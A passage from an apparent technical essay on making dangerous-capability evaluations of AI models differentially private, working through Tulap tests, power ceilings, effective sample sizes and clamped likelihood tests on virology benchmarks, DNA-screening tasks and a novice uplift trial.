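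The evaluator still has to choose m. A model whose true success rate is θ₀, the threshold, gets x of n independent items right with the binomial probability C(n, x) · θ₀^x · (1 − θ₀)^(n−x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items out of n. Weighting each rejection probability by this and adding up gives the rate of false alarms at the threshold, and the evaluator sets it equal to α:

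Σ C(n, x) · θ₀^x · (1 − θ₀)^(n−x) · F(x − m) = α, summed over x from 0 to n.

Raising m lowers the sum smoothly, so exactly one m solves the equation. For 100 items with θ₀ = 50%, ε = 1 and α = 5%, the cut-off is 58.51.

The random fraction in the third step makes an exact solution possible. With whole-number noise, the cut-off can only move in steps of one item, which limited the evaluator to a false alarm rate of 3.6% in the 20-item example. With Tulap noise, the evaluator can use the full 5%. Power against a model with a true rate of 60% then rises from 73% to 76%, still well below the 87% of the exact verdict.

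The evaluator can also publish the noisy count itself, Z = x + N. This is ε-differentially private too, and by post-processing so is anything that readers calculate from it. Awan and Slavković give a short algorithm for the p-value, which is the lowest level at which the test would still reject:

1. For every possible count x from 0 to n, work out F(x − Z).
2. For every x, work out the binomial probability of that count at the threshold θ₀.
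3. Multiply the two numbers for each x and add up the products.

Suppose the noisy count on the 100-item test is 62.0. The p-value for a threshold of 50% is then 0.010, which is below 0.05, so the verdict is "above". Readers who disagree about the right baseline, for example 22.1% or 40%, can each repeat the calculation with their own threshold and the same noisy count. Awan and Slavković also derive confidence intervals from the noisy count. Publishing only the verdict has the same ε but usually reveals less in practice, because all noisy counts on one side of the cut-off give the same verdict.

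### Why no other private test has more power

A test is *uniformly most powerful* if no other test at the same level has higher power against any alternative. The proof that the Tulap test has this property is short.

If a rival test is private and has the same level as the Tulap test, their rejection probability curves cross at most once, with the Tulap test rejecting less often at low counts and more often at high ones. Once the Tulap test is at least as likely as the rival to reject at some count, the same holds at every higher count. This is because the Tulap test's rejection probability at the next count is the highest the privacy inequalities allow, while the rival starts from a lower or equal probability and obeys the same inequalities.

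High counts are relatively more likely when the true success rate is higher, so moving rejections from low counts to high counts, while keeping the false alarm rate the same, can only raise the power. Because m depends on θ₀ and α but not on the alternative, the same test is best against a model with a true rate of 55%, 65% or 95%.

Some of the practical benefit is that the test has the intended false alarm rate. An older method by Duy Vu and Slavković adds Laplace noise, which has a continuous, bell-like distribution with a sharp peak, and then treats the noisy count as normally distributed. In simulations with 30 records at ε = 1, Awan and Slavković found that this method loses only a little power, but that its false alarm rate is above the intended 5% when the threshold is low and below it when the threshold is high. A threshold of 22.1% is fairly low, so an evaluator using this approximation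 on a small test might wrongly announce "above" more often than it had promised.

The proof assumes that each item has a single right-or-wrong grade. SecureBio averages over at least ten runs, and Reflection AI pools three runs, so an item's grade can be a fraction such as 0.7. The noise would still protect a total of fractional grades, because replacing one item changes the total by at most 1, but the binomial probabilities used to compute the p-value would be wrong. One remedy is to count an item as right if the model solves it in most of its runs. This changes what the score means, so the evaluator should set the threshold on the same scale.

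### What the noise costs in items and in power

The variance of Tulap noise is

Var N = 2e^−ε / (1 − e^−ε)² + 1/12,

which is close to 2/ε² when ε is small. The standard deviation, its square root, is 1.4 items at ε = 1, 2.8 items at ε = 0.5 and 14.1 items at ε = 0.1. It doesn't depend on how many items the test has.

Chance already moves the number correct around. If a model's true success rate is θ, the count on n independent items has variance nθ(1 − θ), and the noise adds Var N to that. We can express the damage as an effective sample, the number of items that would give the same precision without any privacy noise. It equals n multiplied by the share

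nθ(1 − θ) / (nθ(1 − θ) + Var N).

For a true accuracy near one half, about where current models are on the VCT, this gives:

| Privacy loss | Noise, in items | Effective sample from 300 items | Effective sample from 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 1.4 | 292 (97%) | 93 (93%) |
| ε = 0.5 | 2.8 | 271 (90%) | 76 (76%) |
| ε = 0.1 | 14.1 | 82 (27%) | 11 (11%) |

At ε = 1, protecting every grade on a 300-item test reduces precision as much as removing eight questions would. SecureBio discarded far more than that when it reviewed the original submissions. At ε = 0.1, the same test is only as precise as an unprotected test of 82 questions. To keep 90% of its effective sample size, a test needs about 70 questions at ε = 1, about 285 at ε = 0.5 and about 7,200 at ε = 0.1, which is more than any expert-written virology test will have any time soon.

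The formula gives a slightly higher effective share when the true rate is near one half. At a true rate of 22.1%, the count varies less on its own, so the added noise makes up more of the total variation. With 300 items and ε = 0.1, the effective share is 21%, compared with 27% at one half.

An evaluator probably cares more about power than about variance. The next table gives the probability of an "above" verdict for a model whose true success rate is 65%, using 100 items, a threshold of 50% and a significance level of exactly 5%. I calculated these figures from the exact binomial and Tulap distributions.

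| Privacy loss | Cut-off | Power |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 59, and 58 about a quarter of the time | 92.0% |
| ε = 1 | 58.5 | 90.4% |
| ε = 0.5 | 59.4 | 84.7% |
| ε = 0.1 | 74.3 | 22.1% |

(Without noise, announcing "above" at 59 or more gives a level of 4.4%. Announcing it at 58 about a quarter of the time brings the level up to 5%, which makes the comparison fair.)

The power in the bottom row is lower than the effective sample suggests. If the total error were normally distributed with the same variance, the power at ε = 0.1 would be about 26%. Tulap noise produces large errors more often than a normal distribution does, so the evaluator has to raise the cut-off. With 300 items instead of 100, the power at ε = 0.1 rises to about 89%.

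All of this concerns a model fairly close to the threshold. On a hypothetical 279-item test with Anthropic's threshold of 22.1%, a model that got 162 items right (58%, the score of Mythos 5.1) would be well above it. Even at ε = 0.1, where the cut-off is about 87 items, the private test would fail to announce "above" only about 0.03% of the time. With a threshold of 40% and the same ε, the cut-off would be about 138 items and the failure rate about 4.5%. An evaluator that expects a clear result can therefore use very strong privacy, but it has to choose ε before it sees the count, because choosing ε afterwards would itself reveal something about the data.

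How much noise is tolerable also depends on how stable the score is without it. When Anthropic updated its VCT software in 2026, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for the danger it is assessing. On 300 items, a four-point shift is 12 items, which is more than eight times the standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 and a little less than the standard deviation at ε = 0.1. It would be odd to accept the software change but reject a noisy verdict at ε = 1 as too inaccurate.

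Even without noise, the exact verdict on a test of this size leaks little. With 300 items, the last unknown grade decides the verdict less than 5% of the time, even for a model right at the threshold, compared with up to 18% in the 20-item example. So on a large test, noise reduces accuracy only slightly, but it also prevents less leakage from a single verdict. It becomes more useful when the evaluator reuses the same items.

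### Presuming danger or presuming safety

The null hypothesis in the calculations so far is that the model is safe. A more cautious evaluator would instead take as the null hypothesis that the model is at or above the threshold.

Noise lowers the power of both tests, so more verdicts default to whatever the evaluator presumed. The powers in the table apply to both tests because 50% is in the middle of the scale. If the evaluator presumes danger, they are also the probabilities of clearing a model with a true rate of 35%.

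| Privacy loss, 100 items | Presuming safety: a 65% model escapes "above" | Presuming danger: a 35% model is "not cleared" |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| ε = 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| ε = 0.5 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| ε = 0.1 | 77.9% | 77.9% |

Although the numbers are the same under either presumption, strong privacy on a small test lets most of the dangerous models through if models are presumed safe, and holds back most of the harmless ones if models are presumed dangerous. Developers of the harmless models held back then have to keep unnecessary safeguards or pay for more testing.

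The default presumption also affects who wants a better test. If the evaluator presumes danger, noise hurts the developer of a harmless model, who then has a reason to ask for more items or a larger ε. If the evaluator presumes safety, a developer that wants to avoid the verdict "above" benefits from a weak test and can ask for more noise in the name of confidentiality. For severe harms, this seems a strong argument for presuming danger whenever a verdict includes privacy noise.

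The presumption matters most for models near the threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% passes 95% of the time if the evaluator presumes safety and 5% of the time if it presumes danger, with or without noise. Anthropic's rule for a notable score uses neither presumption. It compares the observed score directly with 22.1%, so a model with a true rate of exactly 22.1% would score above the threshold about half the time.

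An evaluator that finds both presumptions too crude can report a third result, "unresolved". The p-values for the two null hypotheses add up to 1, so both tests can use the same noisy count and the privacy loss stays at ε. On the 100-item test at ε = 1, a noisy count of at least 58.5 would mean "above", at most 41.5 would mean "below", and anything between would be unresolved. At ε = 0.1, the unresolved range runs from 25.7 to 74.3, about half the scale. Someone then has to decide how to treat an unresolved model, which reintroduces a presumption but makes it explicit.

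### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

Whether 1.4 items of noise is a lot depends on what the score is supposed to measure. NIST, the US standards institute, published *New Report* in February 2026 to introduce its publication NIST AI 800-3. The report distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one average without saying which they mean.

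If an evaluator only wants to know how a model does on these particular questions, there is no sampling error, because the evaluator has asked all of them. The model may still answer the same question differently on different runs, but averaging over repeated runs reduces this error. Privacy noise may then be the largest error left. If the questions are a sample from a wider population, the score also has sampling error, which is usually far larger than the privacy noise.

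SecureBio's result for GPT-5.5 makes a useful example. It reports 52.0% ± 0.3% over at least ten runs of the 322 questions. A margin that small can't include the luck of which questions made it into the test: for one run of 322 independent items, that alone gives a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The 0.3 presumably describes variation between runs. If we treat it as a standard error, hypothetical Tulap noise would change the uncertainty as follows:

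| Quantity | No privacy noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 322 questions | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Accuracy on questions like them | about 2.8 points | about 2.8 points | about 5.2 points |

At ε = 1 the noise nearly doubles the uncertainty about these 322 questions but makes no visible difference to the uncertainty about the wider population. (With ten runs per question the 2.8 would be somewhat smaller, since NIST notes that more trials per item also make generalized accuracy more precise.)

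The cut-offs also differ. On the 100-item test at ε = 1, an evaluator that asks only whether the model got more than 50 of these items right has to allow only for privacy noise, and can announce "above" from a noisy count of 52.3. An evaluator asking about the wider population of items needs 58.5. At ε = 0.1 the cut-offs are much closer, at 73.0 and 74.3, because privacy noise makes up nearly all of the margin.

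Danger thresholds are nearly always about the wider population of problems. A regulator wants to know about the problems a malicious user would run into, which will not be the 279 questions in the VCT. The binomial test is the right one for that purpose, and on a few hundred items, privacy at ε = 1 weakens it very little.

It is less clear what population of questions the VCT represents. SecureBio kept questions that its experts considered important and that non-experts couldn't answer with a search engine, so they are harder than randomly chosen laboratory problems. A 52% success rate is best read as an estimate of how a model would do on further questions that pass the same filter, rather than of how often it would fix a problem in a real experiment.

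Questions also differ in difficulty and may share a topic. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. When NIST fitted them to the results of 22 language models on three public benchmarks, they measured performance more precisely than simple averages in many cases. But a mixed model uses every grade on every question, while the Tulap test uses only the total. An evaluator that wanted the extra precision would need a different private method, and the proof that the Tulap test is the most powerful would not apply to that method.

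## Evaluations with ten tasks or fewer

The Virology Capabilities Test has enough questions to absorb some privacy noise, but Anthropic also runs two much smaller biological evaluations. One consists of two long-form virology tasks, each scored from start to finish. The other covers DNA synthesis screening and has ten target pathogens, each counted here as one task. The results for Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, and those for Claude Mythos 5.1 from the September card.

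| Evaluation | Threshold | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | score above 0.80 | 0.802 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | score above 0.80 | 0.872 | 0.87 |
| DNA synthesis screening | success on all 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The 7 and the 1 may be counts of slightly different things. In September, Anthropic defined success as meeting all five grading criteria, while the July card refers to evading screening on at least one method. Anthropic also raised the threshold for its higher level of concern from success on at least one pathogen to success on all ten. It plans to retire the screening evaluation because it doubts that the scores are very informative about whether the designs would work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November.

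Anthropic publishes these results exactly, so the private verdicts below are illustrations.

### A ceiling on power

With so few tasks, differential privacy limits the power of every possible test, however well the tasks are designed.

Take any ε-differentially private test with level α on n tasks, and let φ(x) again be the probability of an "above" verdict when the results are x. Any two sets of results x and y differ in at most n tasks, so by group privacy

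φ(x) ≤ e^(nε) · φ(y).

This is true for every y, so it is also true if we average the right-hand side over the results that a harmless model would produce. That average is the false alarm rate, which is at most α. Therefore φ(x) ≤ α · e^(nε) for every x, even a perfect score. Averaging over the results of a dangerous model gives

power ≤ α · e^(nε).

With ten tasks, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the ceiling on the probability of detecting a dangerous model is 0.05 · e, or about 0.14. Suppose harmless models always fail all ten tasks and dangerous models always pass all ten. Anyone who saw the results could tell them apart, but the private test would miss a dangerous model at least 86% of the time.

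At larger ε the formula can exceed 1, and then a second limit takes over. Applying the same argument to the probability of "below" shows that power is also at most 1 − (1 − α) · e^(−nε). The recurrence of Awan and Slavković rises as fast as both kinds of inequality allow. If it starts at 5% for a model that fails everything, it therefore gives the best power that any private test can reach when the results separate perfectly:

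| Tasks | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 96.8% | 13.6% |
| 33 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 81.6% |

The first row applies to the long-form virology tasks, because Anthropic compares each task's score with 0.80 separately. A verdict on one task depends on a single record, and the verdict must hide that record to be private. Combining the two tasks into one verdict helps, but reaching 80% power would require ε = 1.39, again assuming perfect separation.

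The table makes the ten-pathogen evaluation look better than it is, because the evaluation's threshold is success on all ten. A model that succeeds on nine falls below the threshold and a model that succeeds on ten meets it, but their results differ in only one record. At ε = 1, a test that falsely flags the first model 5% of the time can flag the second at most 13.6% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires ε = 2.77. The old threshold for high concern, success on at least one pathogen, has the same problem, because the results of a model with no successes and a model with one can also differ in only one record.

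An evaluator could avoid this problem by leaving a gap. For example, it could limit false alarms for models that succeed on up to three pathogens and require high power only against models that succeed on eight or more. Five records then separate the two groups, and the best possible power is 96.9% at ε = 1 and 60.9% at ε = 0.5. However, the evaluator would guarantee nothing about models that succeed on four to seven pathogens, a range that includes the published result for Opus 5.

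### When the noise exceeds the luck of the draw

Real results never separate perfectly. Suppose a harmless model passes half of all such tasks, a dangerous one passes 90%, and the evaluator has ten tasks and a level of 5%. The exact binomial test from the virology example then performs as follows:

| Privacy loss | Power against a 90% model | Effective sample near 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 90.9% | 10 |
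| ε = 2 | 83.9% | 8.5 |
| ε = 1 | 67.5% | 5.7 |
| ε = 0.5 | 29.9% | 2.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 7.4% | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.1, the test flags a dangerous model 7.4% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time, so its verdict provides little evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

There is a simple rule for when this starts to happen. At a true success rate θ, the variance of the count, nθ(1 − θ), equals that of the noise, about 2/ε², when

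n = 2 / (ε² · θ(1 − θ)),

which is 8/ε² near 50% accuracy. The crossover is therefore 8 items at ε = 1, 32 at ε = 0.5 and 800 at ε = 0.1. At the crossover the noise has cut the effective sample in half. At a true rate of 10%, the crossover at ε = 1 rises to 22 items.

Solving for ε instead gives about 2.8/√n near 50% accuracy, which is 0.16 for 300 questions, 0.89 for ten tasks and 2 for two tasks. McMillan, Smith and Ullman (2022), in *Instance-Optimal Differentially Private Estimation*, prove a general version for a broad class of distributions that includes right-or-wrong grades. When ε is below the order of 1/√n, privacy noise dominates the sampling error. Above it, an evaluator can have privacy without increasing the error by more than a constant factor. The size of that constant matters much less with a thousand records than with ten, where it decides whether the evaluation works.

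### Running the same task again

Evaluators often run each task several times, and it is tempting to count ten runs of ten tasks as 100 results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why this is wrong. He splits the variance of an average score on n questions, each answered K times, into two parts:

Var(average) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

Here x is the model's long-run success rate on a question, so Var(x) measures how much questions differ in difficulty for that model. E[σ²] is the variance of its answers to the same question, averaged over questions. More runs shrink only the E[σ²] part, so shrinking the Var(x) part requires more questions.

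In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. With ten tasks, the standard error is 15.8 percentage points with one run each, 10 points with ten runs each and 9.1 points with infinitely many. An analyst who treated the 100 answers from ten runs of each task as independent would report 5 points, half the true figure. Unlimited runs of ten tasks give the same standard error as one run each of 30 different tasks.

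Repeated runs don't raise the power ceiling either. Replacing a task replaces all of its runs, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for each answer weakens to ε = 10 for a task with ten runs. The evaluator should average each task's runs before adding noise to the sum of the averages. Each task then counts as one record, and the exponent in the ceiling is still the number of tasks.

Averaging over repeated runs also makes the privacy noise matter more. In Miller's example, unlimited runs reduce the sampling variance of the total from n/4 to n/12, while the privacy noise stays the same. The crossover therefore moves from 8/ε² to 24/ε² tasks. With ten tasks at ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the remaining sampling error. Adding this noise therefore removes much of the precision that the evaluator paid for with reruns.

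How the evaluator combines the runs can matter more than the number of runs. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one pathogen, where it met all five criteria exactly once, so the published count of 1 depends on a single run. If an evaluator credits a task after any success, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of getting credit within ten runs, so extra runs push the count up. Taking the best of several model snapshots, as Anthropic did for Opus 5 to estimate the ceiling of the model's ability, has a similar effect. Both methods are sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but the false alarm rate calculated for a single run no longer applies.

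### Items that belong together

Dividing a long task into parts also yields fewer independent records than it appears to, because the grades on the parts are correlated. A virology task might have 50 rubric points that an evaluator could count as separate items, but a model that misunderstands the task will probably lose many of them at once.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for this situation. For every pair of items in the same group, they multiply the two items' deviations from the mean and add the product to the usual variance. If the items in a group always succeed or fail together, each group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, so ignoring the passages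 would have made the result look three times too precise. On another reading test, RACE-H, the two differed by only 10%.

Clusters of related items reduce precision and also weaken privacy, and the two effects compound. Suppose an evaluation has 50 items in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between items in the same group. Without privacy noise, it has the precision of about 17 independent items. If the evaluator wants ε = 1 for each whole group, group privacy requires ε = 0.2 for each item, which raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 items to 7.1. The effective sample is then about 7 items, compared with 43 for 50 independent items with ε = 1 each.

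The evaluator could instead protect only single items. This would usually be a mistake for rubric points, because the secret is more likely to be how to carry out the task than whether the model earned a particular point.

### Error bars that are too short

Many evaluators calculate error bars with the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. The usual 95% interval is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller recommends this method for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it fails badly with fewer than a few hundred questions.

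The method was tested on simulated evaluations, where the true success rates were known. The simulation drew 100 success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, it generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. The test measured how often each kind of interval contained the true rate, and the experiment was repeated five times.

Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With ten questions, an exact calculation for the same set-up gives about 77%. Much of this shortfall comes from models that get everything right or everything wrong. Their estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the true rate were known exactly. With ten questions and evenly spread success rates, this happens two times in eleven. Bootstrap intervals, which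 resample the observed results thousands of times, also did poorly.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. Both came close to the intended coverage even in small samples. When the questions were few and came in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage, while the ordinary normal interval and Miller's clustered version did not.

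In the screening results, the normal interval for 1 success in 10 runs from −9% to 29%, although a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 2% to 40%. For 7 successes in 10, the Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%. The two Wilson intervals just touch, even on the generous assumption that the ten pathogens are a random sample of similar tasks.

Private tests that rely on the normal approximation share this flaw, but the exact binomial test does not.

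### Rubric scores and clamping

The long-form tasks have scores such as 0.81 rather than right-or-wrong answers, so the binomial test doesn't apply directly. The evaluator could count any score above 0.80 as a pass, but the test would then treat 0.81 and 0.99 alike.

*The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (Canonne, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) studies how to use the whole score. It assumes that the evaluator can describe the distribution of a harmless model's scores, Q, and that of a dangerous model's scores, P. Without privacy, the best test adds up the log-likelihood ratio, log(P(x)/Q(x)), for the score x on each task and compares the total with a cut-off. A score that dangerous models get far more often than harmless ones adds a large positive amount.

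Privacy makes large amounts expensive, because the noise has to hide the biggest change that one task could make. Canonne and colleagues therefore clamp the ratio, which means replacing any value above an upper limit b with b and any value below a lower limit a with a. Then they add up the clamped values, add Laplace noise and check whether the total is above zero. One task can change the sum by at most b − a, so the noise needs a scale of (b − a)/ε. (The paper prints a different expression at this point, apparently by mistake.)

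This invented example has ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 4, and uses ε = 1. A formula in the paper sets one of the limits to ε and the other to a value no further from zero than ε.

| Score | Harmless model | Dangerous model | Log-likelihood ratio | After clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | −2.30 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | −1.10 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 15% | 20% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 4% | 30% | 2.01 | 1 |
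| 4 | 1% | 35% | 3.56 | 1 |

Over ten tasks, the clamped total averages 6.1 for a dangerous model and −4.2 for a harmless one, and the noise has a scale of about 1.6. The test wrongly flags a harmless model about 6% of the time and misses a dangerous one about 3% of the time. Without clamping, the averages would be further apart, at 16.8 and −13.2, but the noise would need a scale of 5.9. Clamping raises the dangerous model's average from 2.9 to 3.7 times the noise scale.

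Ten tasks are enough here because the two distributions are very different and ε is 1. At ε = 0.1, each task can move the total by at most 0.1 in either direction, so ten tasks can move it by at most 1, while the noise has a scale of about 1.8. The power ceiling holds for both rubric scores and right-or-wrong grades because its proof doesn't depend on what a record contains.

### How many tasks the clamped test needs

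Canonne and colleagues define the sample complexity as the number of records after which a test says "dangerous" at least two thirds more often for a dangerous model than for a harmless one (in percentage points, a gap of 67). They prove that, up to constant factors, the best private test needs

1 / (ε · τ + (1 − τ) · H²(P′, Q′))

records, and that the clamped test achieves this.

τ measures how much of one distribution lies above e^ε times the other. A single score from that part could nearly determine the test's result, which privacy doesn't allow, so each such score contributes only about ε. P′ and Q′ are the two distributions after removing this excess and rescaling. The remaining scores are weak enough evidence that the test can use them almost in full. H² is the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, which also determines the sample complexity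 without privacy.

Two cases with right-or-wrong grades make the formula concrete. In the first, a harmless model has a success rate slightly below one half and a dangerous one is slightly above it, with a gap of g between them. The best private test needs on the order of

1/g² + 1/(g · ε)

tasks. The first term is the ordinary cost of telling two similar rates apart, and the second is the cost of privacy. For a gap of 0.1, they are 100 and 10/ε, so privacy is cheap at ε = 1 and doubles the cost at ε = 0.1.

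In the second case, a harmless model never succeeds and a dangerous one succeeds at a small rate g. Without privacy, a single success proves that the model is not harmless, and the evaluator needs on the order of 1/g tasks to see one. Privacy raises this to 1/(g · ε), because no single success may decide the verdict. Many dangerous-capability evaluations resemble this case, because evaluators look for the first time a model does something no earlier model could do. Privacy weakens this kind of evidence most.

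The theorem leaves out the constants, so an evaluator can't use it to decide whether ten tasks are enough. Chen, Pasupathy and Awan (2026), in *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses*, point out that fixed clamping limits also don't give the right constants. Cutting strong scores down to b loses some evidence and makes the effective sample smaller than it could be, even with many records. They also note that nobody has found a formula for the most powerful private test beyond simple settings such as right-or-wrong grades.

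### Setting the limits from the data

Chen and colleagues choose the clamping limits from the data, so that they cut off only the few most extreme values. The data are confidential, so this step needs noise too. Their algorithm finds a chosen quantile, for example the value below which 5% of the records lie, by a noisy binary search:

1. Start with a range that is certain to contain the answer, and take its midpoint.
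2. Count the records at or below the midpoint, and add normally distributed noise to the count.
3. If the noisy count is too low, keep the upper half of the range, and otherwise keep the lower half.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, T.

The algorithm clamps the records to the limits it found, then publishes a noisy average. As the number of records grows, the resulting test becomes as efficient as the best non-private test, including constant factors.

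With ten tasks, though, the search for the limits fails before the test begins. Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the search misses the right quantile by fewer than

√(2T · ln(T/β)) / ε + 1

places in the ranking. For ten steps, a 95% guarantee and ε = 1, that is about 11 places. Among 1,000 scores, 11 places is about 1%. Among ten scores, it allows any answer at all. The proof also assumes that no two records fall into the same small interval at the end of the search, whereas coarse rubric scores produce many ties.

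Chen and colleagues say their method performs well with relatively small samples, meaning hundreds to thousands of records. An evaluator with only a handful of tasks would do better to use fixed limits, chosen from older models' scores before testing the new model. Fixed limits waste some evidence but use none of the privacy budget.

They also use a different definition of ε, Gaussian differential privacy, in which ε = 1 makes detecting a changed record as hard as telling apart two normal distributions whose averages are one standard deviation apart. An observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate can then detect the change up to 26% of the time, compared with 13.6% under the definition used so far. For ten tasks at ε = 0.1, the power ceiling rises to the same 26%. An evaluator could report the same ε while giving less protection and getting a better test, so it needs to publish which definition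 it uses.

### Splitting ten tasks into smaller tests

Some private methods work with any existing test. They split the records into groups, run an ordinary test on each group, count the groups where the test rejects the null hypothesis, and add noise to that count. Each record is in only one group, so changing one record changes the count by at most 1. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to work out how sensitive the test itself is to a single record, which is useful when the test statistic is complicated.

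Canonne and colleagues note that this approach needs at most on the order of 1/ε times as many records as the test without privacy. This may be acceptable for large datasets. Chen and colleagues describe two recent wrappers of this kind, which control the false alarm rate but have limited power.

With ten tasks, the groups are so small that their tests have little power. In the earlier example, a harmless model passes 50% of tasks and a dangerous one passes 90%. If the ten tasks are split into five pairs, a harmless model passes both tasks in a pair 25% of the time. To keep each pair's test at a 5% level, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that the model is harmless only a fifth of the time when the model passes both. Each test then has a power of 16%. Combining the five tests with the best noise at ε = 1 gives an overall power of 11%.

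A better design rejects whenever the model passes both tasks in a pair and relies on the final step to control false alarms, which raises the power to 50%. But adding noise directly to the number of tasks passed, without splitting, gives 67.5% power. Splitting reduces ten results to five and loses the distinction between passing one task in a pair and passing neither.

### More tasks, a larger ε or a pooled verdict

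More tasks would solve the problem, if the evaluator can get them. Miller gives a formula for how many questions an evaluation needs to detect a given difference between two models. His example, a difference of three percentage points, takes 969 questions. Adapting the formula to one model and a fixed threshold, and adding the variance of the privacy noise, gives rough numbers for an evaluator that wants 80% power to tell a 70% success rate from a 50% threshold:

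| Privacy loss | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 39 |
| ε = 1 | 46 |
| ε = 0.5 | 60 |
| ε = 0.1 | about 200 |

Most of the increase from ten tasks comes from the first row. Even without privacy, ten tasks are too few to tell these two models apart reliably. Once the evaluator has added enough to do so, privacy at ε = 1 requires only seven more. But expert tasks are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 labelled legal contracts with an estimated cost of about $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per document, and a long virology task with a detailed rubric may well cost more. Each new task is also another hazardous document that someone has to guard.

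Raising ε takes no extra work. At ε = 2, the ten-task test has 84% power against a model that passes 90% of tasks, close to the 91% it would have without noise. But an observer who knows the other nine results, and thinks the last is equally likely to be a pass or a fail, could become 88% sure of that result, compared with 73% at ε = 1.

Exact verdicts leak most on small evaluations, so noise is most useful where it also does the most damage to accuracy. If the cut-off is nine out of ten and a model passes 90% of such tasks, there is a 39% chance that the last unknown result decides an exact verdict, compared with less than 5% on 300 items. For a single verdict on ten tasks, ε = 2 seems a defensible compromise to me, since it still leaves real doubt about each result. It is much harder to defend if the evaluator plans to reuse the tasks.

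The evaluator can also pool several small evaluations and publish one verdict on all of them. Suppose ten organisations each have ten tasks that measure the same capability. With separate verdicts at ε = 1, each has an effective sample of 5.7 tasks, or 57 in total. A single verdict on all 100 tasks adds noise only once, so its effective sample is 93. The organisations have to trust whoever collects the results.

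Pooling different kinds of evaluation works less well. If an evaluator averaged the success rates on the two long-form virology tasks, the ten pathogens and 300 multiple-choice questions, replacing one virology task could move the average by 17 percentage points. The noise that hides such a change at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 24 points. Counting all 312 items equally would reduce that to less than half a point, but the two virology tasks would then make up 0.6% of the score, and passing or failing both would have almost no effect on the verdict.

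## Uplift trials, where the records are people

A model that answers virology questions well may still be of little use to a beginner. An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps by comparing people who have its help with people who do not. The data are the participants' results, which changes what differential privacy can protect.

### Novices in a laboratory

As of February 2026, the largest public trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers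 that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but they used materials chosen to be harmless. Staff graded the results without knowing which arm a sample came from.

The primary outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data fit model access cutting the completion rate to about a quarter about as well as they fit it multiplying the rate by about two and a half.

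Other results favoured the models slightly. The model arm had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant. The largest was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%. More people got through in the model arm than in the other arm at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high in the model arm, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

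The researchers conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures but did provide a modest benefit. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because models and users' skill with them keep improving.

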